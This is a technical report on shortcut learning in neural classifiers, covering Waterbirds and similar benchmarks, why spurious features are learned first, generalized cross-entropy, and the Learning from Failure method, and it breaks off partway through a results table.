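# Training neural networks to rely on shortcut features: loss-based and sampling-based methods

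## What a shortcut-reliant network is and why anyone trains one

Neural networks that classify images or text often depend on features that predict the label in their training data but have little to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they also study it under the names spurious correlation, dataset bias, simplicity bias and group robustness. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes networks meant to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in different hospitals' scans instead of signs of the disease. Most work on the problem tries to prevent this reliance, but one family of methods first trains a network to depend on the shortcut as heavily as possible and then uses its mistakes.

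The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, the one the network should use. The background is the shortcut feature, which predicts the label in these images but isn't what the network is meant to classify.

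An example is bias-aligned if a rule based only on the background classifies it correctly, as with a gull on the sea, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

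In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) formally define a dataset as biased when the shortcut feature a makes the label y almost certain, or H(y | a) ≈ 0, and a network could learn a rule based on a. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. On the counts above, the label of a Waterbirds photograph has 0.78 bits of uncertainty before the background is known and 0.24 bits afterwards, so the dataset meets the entropy condition only loosely. The shortcut is also more reliable for land backgrounds, where 98.4% of the birds are landbirds, than for water backgrounds, where 85.2% are waterbirds, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports.

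### Ordinary training, and how to see where it fails

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Every example counts equally in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms. A network that sorts the photographs by background alone classifies 4,555 of them correctly. The other 240 still add to the loss, and a large network will eventually fit those as well. It can do this by learning what distinguishes the birds, or by fitting the exceptions one at a time, which is known as memorization and helps very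 little with new photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way until it classified every training photograph correctly, in all four groups. On test photographs, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The second network classified photographs almost entirely by their background, which was not apparent from its average accuracy.

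Three other measures expose the problem. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the shortcut and the label are uncorrelated. Nam and colleagues build this set by taking the same number of examples from every group. Bias-conflicting accuracy is accuracy on the same test set without the bias-aligned examples. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

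| | Share of training set | Ordinary training | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Unbiased accuracy | | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | | 73.0% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 72.6% | 0% |

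*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the group accuracies under "ordinary training". The last column describes a hypothetical network that uses only the background, and the remaining accuracies follow by arithmetic. The two networks differ by 2.3 points in average accuracy and 72.6 points in worst-group accuracy.

Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set before averaging. Without this weighting, the ordinary network in the table would average about 86%. Worst-group accuracy also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues got 72.6% from ordinary training where Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0%, most likely because Liu and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy.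 Tuning alone can probably change the result by twelve points, which is a good reason to be wary of small improvements on this dataset.

### What the mistakes are good for

Someone who wants a network to recognize birds on any background may not know which training photographs break the usual pairing of bird and background. Waterbirds includes this information because its builders chose the backgrounds, but most datasets lack it. Liu and colleagues point out that to get it for a dataset of online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. The annotators would also have to suspect the shortcut beforehand.

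The imaginary background-only network avoids this problem. It misclassifies exactly 240 training photographs, the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, so we can find them without labeling any backgrounds. The central idea is that if a network uses only the shortcut, its errors identify the examples where the shortcut fails. Researchers therefore deliberately train a network to rely on the shortcut, called the biased network. The training examples it misclassifies are its error set. They then train a second network, the robust network, with extra weight on the error set, so that it can no longer achieve a low training loss by relying on the background.

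It matters that the biased network learns only the shortcut. If it has also learned something about birds, it classifies some of the exceptions correctly, and the error set leaves them out. If it has memorized the training data, the error set is empty. The error set can also include examples that aren't exceptions to the shortcut. Liu and colleagues used an ordinary network, stopped early, as their biased network. Its error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Going by the group figures they report, just over half of the set was waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. They suspect that this happened because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. An error set therefore reflects both the shortcut and whatever else makes an example hard. This one was still good enough for the robust network to reach 86.7% accuracy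 on its worst group, although Liu and colleagues still needed group labels for a small validation set to choose their settings.

A shortcut-reliant network is mainly used to help train a robust one, but it can also be used to build tests. The shortcut does not help on examples where this network fails, so a test made of them shows how much another network depends on the shortcut. Dataset builders were already doing something similar by 2019. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) lists several language datasets whose makers had removed examples that simple baselines could solve. Nam and colleagues also suggest looking through the hard examples for shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

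In fairness research, "amplification" usually refers to an unintended effect, in which a system comes out more skewed than the data behind it. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), for instance, presents experiments in which diffusion models, a kind of image generator, exaggerated the imbalances of age, gender and race in the face photographs they were trained on. Fairness researchers want to correct this effect, whereas the methods in this report amplify bias deliberately, to produce a network that serves only to help train or test others. Fairness researchers also often try to remove information about gender or ethnicity from a network's internal representations. Clark and colleagues argue that this will not work for the shortcuts they study, because those involve features that the task itself requires. For example, a network can hardly judge whether two sentences contradict each other if it has to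 ignore the word "not".

### The datasets that recur

Eight datasets come up again and again in this work:

- Colored MNIST: 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The task is to read the digit, and the shortcut is its color, since each digit mostly appears in a color of its own.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10: 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of object. Each kind mostly comes with its own type of damage, such as fog, frost or pixelation.
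- Waterbirds: birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, as above.
- CelebA: 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender.
- BFFHQ: photographs of faces. The task is to tell young from old, and the shortcut is again gender, since most of the women are young and most of the men old.
- BAR: 1,941 training photographs of six actions, each in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. The 654 test photographs show the same actions elsewhere.
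- MultiNLI: 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which tends to go with contradiction.
- CivilComments: online comments, toxic or not. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, and the usual evaluation uses 16 overlapping groups.

These datasets differ in ways that affect how to interpret a score. In Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the experimenters decide how often the shortcut holds, typically between 95% and 99.5% of the time. A network that uses only the shortcut gets 10% unbiased accuracy there, because there are ten classes, but 50% on a balanced two-class dataset. This higher baseline can make a score on BFFHQ misleading. *BiaSwap* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that an ordinary network gets 98.6% accuracy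 on bias-aligned faces and 51.0% on bias-conflicting ones. The average of 75% hides this gap, so *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) tests only on the bias-conflicting faces. BAR's training set has no clear exceptions to the shortcut, only photographs that fit it more or less well.

CelebA fits the definitions poorly. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on 55% of the training photographs, while calling nobody blond would be right on 85%. Gender predicts hair color well only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. Accuracy suffers on the blond men, who number 1,387, and Liu and colleagues' ordinary network scored 47.2% on them. Women who are not blond also count as bias-conflicting by the usual convention, but they are the largest of the four groups, and the same network classified 95.1% of them correctly.

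Researchers still use these datasets, though several are small and all are years old. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses Waterbirds as its real-data application. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Colored MNIST, CelebA, Waterbirds and a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also changes the makeup of the minority groups, for example the mix of bird species. One earlier method that did very well on the original data lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy after this change, so a high score on the standard split may not carry over even to slightly different minority groups.

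### From known shortcuts to unknown ones

The two-network scheme was developed in language research to deal with known shortcuts. Crowd workers had written many of the sentence pairs in datasets like MultiNLI, and to save time they often produced a contradiction by negating the sentence they were given. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which should make the task impossible. Its accuracy on SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI, was 61.8%, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label. They used such restricted classifiers as helpers and trained a second model on what the helper could not predict. At the same time, Clark and colleagues developed a similar method, which combined the second model's predictions with those of a bias-only model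 during training. They also applied it to questions about images and about longer texts.

Both methods require someone who knows the shortcut and can build a model limited to it. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method without this requirement. It records which training examples a simple model never learns, or learns and then forgets, and gives the main model an extra round of training on only those examples. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which models that merely match words fail, but fell by 1.3 points on the ordinary MultiNLI test.

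In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced the hand-designed helper with a copy of the main model trained on a small random sample of the data, which they expected to learn surface patterns and little else. An ordinary model scored 61.5% on HANS. Three existing training methods scored between 66.8% and 69.7% with these automatic helpers and between 67.9% and 69.2% with helpers built for the known shortcut, so knowing the shortcut in advance gave almost no advantage on this test.

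Nam and colleagues applied the approach to images in the same year, training the two networks side by side with a modified loss function for the biased one. They do not claim that their method needs no human knowledge. Nobody has to specify the shortcut, but the method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, and someone has to judge whether that is true of a given dataset. If it isn't, the biased network's errors no longer identify the exceptions.

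## Establishing that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task

Nam and colleagues tested this assumption by swapping which of the two features the network had to predict. In their Colored MNIST training set, 99% of the images show a digit in its usual color, so color and digit predict each other about equally well. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the color, and measured the unbiased accuracy of each. As a control, they also trained networks on images in which digit and color were uncorrelated. They made the same comparison on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the two features are the object and the type of corruption.

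| Task | Shortcut | Unbiased accuracy, biased training data | Unbiased accuracy, uncorrelated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Color | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Color | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it substantially lowers unbiased accuracy in only one. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a network trained on the biased data has lower unbiased accuracy than one trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. They don't specify how large the drop must be, and they count the drop from 99.62% to 98.34% as benign.

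A strong correlation is not enough to make a network rely on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports this for artificial data in which the complexity of the core feature's decision boundary could be varied. When the boundary was simple, the network did not rely on the shortcut, however strong the correlation between the two features. A network of fixed size relied on the shortcut more as the boundary became more complicated. Nobody can tell which feature is the shortcut from the images alone, because that also depends on the task. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that methods assuming shortcuts look a certain way fail on Colored MNIST when the task changes from classifying digits to classifying colors.

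### What "easier" means

Nam and colleagues conclude from the swap that color is easier to learn than digit shape. On its own this is somewhat circular, because "easier" then just means that the network ended up using that feature, which doesn't help with a new dataset. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure how simple a function is by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up how much the network's output changes along the way. A function with few ups and downs is simple. A rule based on a digit's color can be simple in this sense, while a rule based on its shape has to combine many pixels.

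Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, or less available by passing it through extra nonlinear layers that the network would have to undo. The core feature always predicted the label 90% of the time. Networks favored the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and when it was available enough, they favored it even though it was less predictive. Because even a statistically optimal classifier would rely somewhat on a predictive shortcut, Hermann and colleagues subtracted that amount from each network's measured reliance.

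A feature's availability can depend simply on its size. In one experiment, the two features were the colors of a circle and a square, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the color of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, or removed the background's color. Each change improved accuracy on birds whose background was associated with the wrong label. This suggests that the background in Waterbirds is an effective shortcut partly because it fills most of the picture.

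### Why the loss on the exceptions first rises

Nam and colleagues showed the order of learning by plotting the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned examples quickly drops to almost zero. The loss on conflicting examples first rises, and starts to fall only once the aligned loss is near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

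The loss on images with unusual colors rises because the network learns to predict the digit from the color, and so gives most of the probability to the wrong digit. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on every image. If learning the color leaves the correct digit with a probability of 0.001, the loss on that image is 6.9. Meanwhile, the aligned images contribute less and less to each update, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Eventually the images with unusual colors dominate the updates, and the network begins to fit them.

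This explains the shape of the curves but not why the color comes first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, answer that question with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how training on one example affects the output on another. For two examples x and x′, it is the product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters:

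K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. If they are perpendicular, the step leaves the output on x unchanged. In an extremely wide network the kernel stays practically constant during training. With squared error as the loss, the network's remaining error can then be split into separate patterns across the training examples, the eigenvectors of the kernel. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and the error along it shrinks independently of the others:

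error at time t = e^(−ηλt) × error at the start

Here η is the learning rate. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern from the training examples to all possible inputs. Lim and colleagues identify shortcuts with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues.

A network with only two weights can show the effect. Its output is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the label y is 1 or −1. The core feature x₂ is equal to the label. The shortcut x₁ is three times as large, so it is 3 or −3, but its sign matches the label in only 95% of examples. The gradient of f with respect to the weights is the input, so the kernel is x · x′. Its eigenvalues, averaged over the examples, are the variances of the data along two perpendicular directions. The average of x₁² is 9, the average of x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is 2.7, which gives variances of 9.83 and 0.17.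 The high-variance direction, (0.96, 0.29), is mostly the shortcut, and the network fits it 56 times as fast as the other direction.

The table shows two examples with the label 1 during training, with both weights starting at zero. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time | Aligned: output | Aligned: squared error | Conflicting: output | Conflicting: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
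| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.62 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Nam and colleagues saw these curves. The error on the conflicting example more than doubles before it falls, and the network misclassifies that example until about time 3.2. The final weights are 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, so the network relies on the shortcut only temporarily here.

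The example also reproduces the swap. If the core feature has size 3 and the shortcut has size 1, the outputs at time 0.3 are 0.95 on the aligned example and 0.79 on the conflicting one. The bias is now benign, although the correlation has not changed.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for when the shortcut leads early in training: βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c. Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The condition holds in the first version of the example, where the left side is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and the right side is 1, but fails after the exchange, when the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 3.

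A direction can get a large eigenvalue from the number of examples that share it, as well as from its size. Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, with large clusters for the aligned examples and small ones for the exceptions. If the cluster centers are perpendicular, a cluster's eigenvalue is σ² + πm², where σ² is the average variance within clusters, π is the cluster's share of the data and m is the distance of its center from zero. A shortcut shared by most of the examples has a large π, which raises its eigenvalue.

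The imbalance can also outlast training. In the best linear fit, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is πm / (σ² + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose m = 1, two aligned clusters hold 47.5% of the data each, and two conflicting clusters hold 2.5% each. When σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 for the aligned clusters and 0.024 for the conflicting ones, a ratio of 13 to 1. When σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The shortcut keeps its influence when the data are noisy because a network that cannot separate the clusters cleanly gets the lowest average loss by favoring the large ones.

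Another explanation attributes shortcut learning to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for moving its outputs further from the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues removed this incentive by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared error produces, which still depends on the shortcut. The incentive for large margins therefore cannot be the only cause.

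### Beyond linear networks

These proofs apply to linear networks and idealized data, and the part about speed also assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues studied other networks experimentally. In a small convolutional ReLU network, the top eigenfunctions responded to the background in Waterbirds and to the edges of the face or the background in CelebA. For larger networks, they define availability as how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenvectors of the kernel. The shortcut was more available than the true label on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MNIST with a small corner patch as the shortcut, but less available when a pretrained network classified dogs and cats.

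The evidence is strongest on Colored MNIST, where the difference in availability was 0.098 ± 0.013 with cross-entropy. On Waterbirds, the difference was 0.015 ± 0.045 with cross-entropy, which is no evidence, although it was 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared error. Lim and colleagues also derived the Waterbirds shortcut label from what the trained network predicted for most of each group, rather than using the background itself. The resulting label was "waterbird on water" against everything else. The network's test predictions matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. I would not put much weight on this result.

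Hermann and colleagues seem to disagree with Lim and colleagues about linear networks. They found these networks nearly unbiased and proved that, for data with very little spread, a wide linear network does not favor the more available feature, while a ReLU network can. The findings differ partly because of this assumption about spread, which Lim and colleagues consider unrealistic, and partly because the two groups measure reliance differently. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, whereas the weights that Lim and colleagues calculate are already those of the best linear fit. A linear network can therefore rely on a shortcut without relying on it more than the training data justify.

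LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved a result for a two-layer ReLU network without treating it as approximately linear. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two differ, so neither of them is any use alone. The third number is the shortcut, and agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. The proof follows training in stages:

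- At first both features grow at similar exponential rates, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d.
- Soon the network's predictions depend entirely on the shortcut.
- The aligned examples now have a small loss and produce only weak gradients, which almost stops the growth of the core feature.

By the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on aligned examples and close to 0% on conflicting ones, even though the same amount of training would have been enough to learn the task without the shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as d grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept a larger share in simulations with d = 100, several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps, while others continued to encode the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported such separate subnetworks from experiments, and also found that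 the network does not always learn the two features in distinct phases. This is a problem for any method that relies on a point in training when the network has learned only the shortcut.

### The same data in a different network

How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network as well as the data. Teney and colleagues used collages that combine a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training set, both halves predict the label equally well. In each of the two test sets, only one half predicts the label, and the other is random. A small ReLU network relied entirely on the digits. When only the photographs predicted the label, its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

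They then searched for other activation functions built from connected line segments. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on a validation set in which only one half of each collage was informative. They obtained one function tuned for digits and one tuned for photographs. When they trained new networks on the original, ambiguous collages, those with the photograph-tuned function relied more on the photographs. The architecture and training images were otherwise the same, so the images and gradient descent do not by themselves determine which feature a network learns first.

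With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The clearest results also required a constraint on the size of the weights, and the effect was weaker on collages of MNIST digits and photographed house numbers. Finding the function required validation data in which the shortcut had been broken, so the result is more useful as evidence about simplicity bias than as a practical way to avoid shortcuts.

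Pretraining can also reverse which is easier to learn, the shortcut or the task. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in a dataset where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs light. Starting from random weights, the network relied on color. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats, relied more on the animals themselves, and the order of availability of the two labels also reversed. Hermann and colleagues found the opposite effect for depth, with more shortcut bias in deeper networks. A bias that is malignant for one network may be benign for another, so a test result for one network should not be carried over to another.

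### Checking before relying on it

The most direct check is to reproduce the loss curves with the network that will serve as the biased one, including its pretrained weights if it has any. This requires shortcut labels for a sample of training examples, including some conflicting examples from every class, so that the average loss on aligned and conflicting examples can be recorded separately during ordinary training. If the conflicting loss rises while the aligned loss drops sharply, the network is learning the shortcut first. If the curves stay together, it probably isn't. Where enough shortcut labels exist, a second check is to train the same network to predict the shortcut instead of the task, as in the swap experiment.

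The comparison should be made within each class. Lim and colleagues describe a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, on which a network without pretraining began by calling every bird a landbird, since most of them are. At that stage all waterbirds had a high loss, whatever their background. The background label had lower availability than the true label and the network learned it more slowly at first, yet the final predictions were closer to the background label than to the true one. A single early measurement, or the kernel measure alone, would have missed the shortcut. For a similar reason, LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the early-stopped network in Just Train Twice needs a minimum amount of training before its mistakes help much in identifying the exceptions.

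The check is weaker without shortcut labels. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends monitoring how difficult examples are for the network early in training. One measure is prediction depth, the smallest number of layers the network needs to classify an example. If the network needs only its first few layers to classify many examples in a task that should be hard, researchers should look at what those examples have in common. A high loss on the remaining examples does not prove that a shortcut exists, because networks also fit mislabeled examples late in training.

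The next step depends on how the check fails. If the network learns the core feature first and its unbiased accuracy stays high, the bias is benign and ordinary training is enough. The error set would then consist of rare, ambiguous or mislabeled examples, and giving them extra weight could make the second network worse. If the network learns both features together, its error set will miss many of the exceptions. Using a smaller network, skipping pretraining, or choosing a loss that favors easy examples may separate the two features better, but each change requires repeating the check. If the network learns the shortcut late but the shortcut still dominates its final predictions, the bias is malignant even though the assumption about order is false. Researchers then have to collect the exceptions later in training, before the network memorizes them, or identify them with group labels.

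## A loss function that favors easy examples

A network that learns the shortcut first does not stay biased under ordinary training, because the exceptions dominate the updates once the network fits everything else. According to *Echoes* (2023), the biased network is commonly either trained ordinarily, as in Just Train Twice, or trained with generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that gives hard examples less weight than cross-entropy does. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) prefers GCE because an ordinary network memorizes the exceptions within a few epochs (passes through the training data), so its usefulness depends heavily on when training stops.

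### The loss and its gradient

For a single example, the loss is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and q is a setting above 0 and at most 1. At q = 1 the loss is simply 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy. To see why, write p^q as e^(q ln p), which is approximately 1 + q ln p when q is small. Then

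(1 − p^q) / q ≈ (1 − 1 − q ln p) / q = −ln p

For any q above 0, the loss on one example cannot exceed 1/q, or 1.43 at q = 0.7. Cross-entropy has no such limit.

The effect on training comes from the gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's parameters is −(1/p)∇p, and the gradient of GCE is −p^(q−1)∇p. The second is p^q times the first:

∇GCE = p^q × ∇CE

For each example, the GCE gradient is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.7, this factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1.

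The loss gradient also depends on ∇p, which differs between easy and hard examples. We can account for this using the logits, the scores that the network's last layer gives each class and that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The derivative of p with respect to the correct class's logit is p(1 − p), so gradient descent raises that logit in proportion to 1 − p under cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) under GCE. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) derives the same expression as the weight that GCE implicitly gives each example.

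Suppose a training set has 990 aligned examples and 10 conflicting ones. Early in training, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the aligned examples and 0.1 on the conflicting ones. Under cross-entropy, the aligned examples have a total influence of 990 × 0.1 = 99 and the conflicting ones 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the conflicting share is 8.3%. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the totals are 92.0 and 1.8, and the conflicting share is 1.9%. If the probabilities later become 0.99 and 0.05, the conflicting share rises to 49% under cross-entropy but only 11% under GCE.

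### How much a single hard example pulls

In the example above, difficult examples still pull harder than easy ones under GCE, though descriptions of the method often suggest the opposite. At q = 0.7, one conflicting example with p = 0.1 pulls about twice as hard as one aligned example with p = 0.9. Conflicting examples contribute a small share of the total pull because there are so few of them and because GCE reduces their individual advantage from a factor of nine to about two.

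| Probability of the correct label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.180 |
| 0.41 | 0.590 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Setting the derivative of p^q(1 − p) to zero gives q(1 − p) = p, so the pull is strongest at p = q/(1 + q), which is 0.41 for q = 0.7. GCE therefore favors examples of medium difficulty. An exception has a weaker pull than an aligned example at p = 0.9 only when its own probability is below about 0.035.

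As the network learns the shortcut, the probabilities it assigns to the correct labels of exceptions fall into that range. At p = 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient from an exception is almost at full strength, while the GCE gradient is less than a hundredth of that. Under GCE, exceptions therefore correct the network less as it follows the shortcut more confidently. GCE cannot create a preference for a shortcut, because if the network never makes confident mistakes on the exceptions, their probabilities stay in the range where the GCE gradient is still large.

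### A loss made for wrong labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, originally introduced GCE to handle mislabeled examples in large datasets. A network trained with cross-entropy eventually memorizes these examples. Mean absolute error is more resistant to wrong labels but trains poorly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its test accuracy never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. They designed GCE as a compromise between the two losses.

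Zhang and Sabuncu gave 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10 randomly chosen labels and measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images. Accuracy was 81.88% with cross-entropy and 87.13% with GCE at q = 0.7. With cross-entropy, the network's average probability for the wrong labels was small at first and then rose quickly as it memorized them, while with GCE it stayed much lower.

Exceptions to a shortcut behave like noise because a network that uses only color cannot distinguish a 7 in the usual color of the 2s from a 2 mislabeled as a 7. Both are rare and contradict a pattern that fits nearly all the other data. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) uses GCE for this reason on X-rays whose source is a shortcut for predicting the patient's condition. The loss on aligned images fell quickly, while the loss on conflicting images stayed much higher.

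The analogy is imperfect because randomly mislabeled images have nothing in common, so a network can fit them only individually. The core feature correctly classifies both the exceptions to a shortcut and the aligned examples, so a network trained with GCE can still learn it. GCE can also do worse than cross-entropy when label errors are systematic. When Zhang and Sabuncu relabeled 40% of the images in certain classes as a similar class, such as cats as dogs, GCE reached 76.74% accuracy, against 80.11% for cross-entropy. They suggest that the network became confident in some of the wrong labels, in which case GCE would not reduce the weight of those examples.

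Where the analogy holds, it causes a problem for the robust network, because giving extra weight to examples the biased network gets wrong also gives extra weight to mislabeled examples.

### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues turned GCE into a method for training robust networks, which they call Learning from Failure. It trains the biased and the robust network side by side from the start, on the same batches of examples. For each batch:

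1. The biased network takes a training step with GCE, with every example counting equally.
2. Each example receives a weight that depends on how well the two networks classify it.
3. The robust network takes a training step with cross-entropy multiplied by these weights.

The weight, which Nam and colleagues call relative difficulty, is

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_R)

where CE_B and CE_R are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the robust network on the example. The biased network learns through GCE, but the weight uses its ordinary cross-entropy. W is close to 1 if only the biased network finds the example hard, and close to 0 if only the robust network does. It stays between 0 and 1, unlike weights based on the inverse of the biased network's probability, which can become very large. To keep the weights stable, Nam and colleagues use a moving average of each example's losses.

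The table gives the weight for some plausible probabilities in a task with ten classes.

| | Biased network: p | Biased network: loss | Robust network: p | Robust network: loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any example, before training | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Aligned example, during training | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Conflicting example, during training | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

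During training, the conflicting example has 28 times the weight of the aligned one. With 990 aligned and 10 conflicting examples at these probabilities, the weights would raise the conflicting examples' share of the gradient on the robust network's logits from 2.3% to 40%.

The weights are useful only if the biased network does worse than the robust network on conflicting examples. If the biased network learned to give the conflicting example's correct label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight would fall from 0.76 to 0.08. If both networks always had the same loss, every weight would be 0.5 and the robust network would in effect be trained as usual.

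### Results at different bias ratios

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned training examples between 95% and 99.5%. They compared their method with ordinary training and with Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. The table shows unbiased accuracy.

| Dataset | Aligned examples | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
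|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
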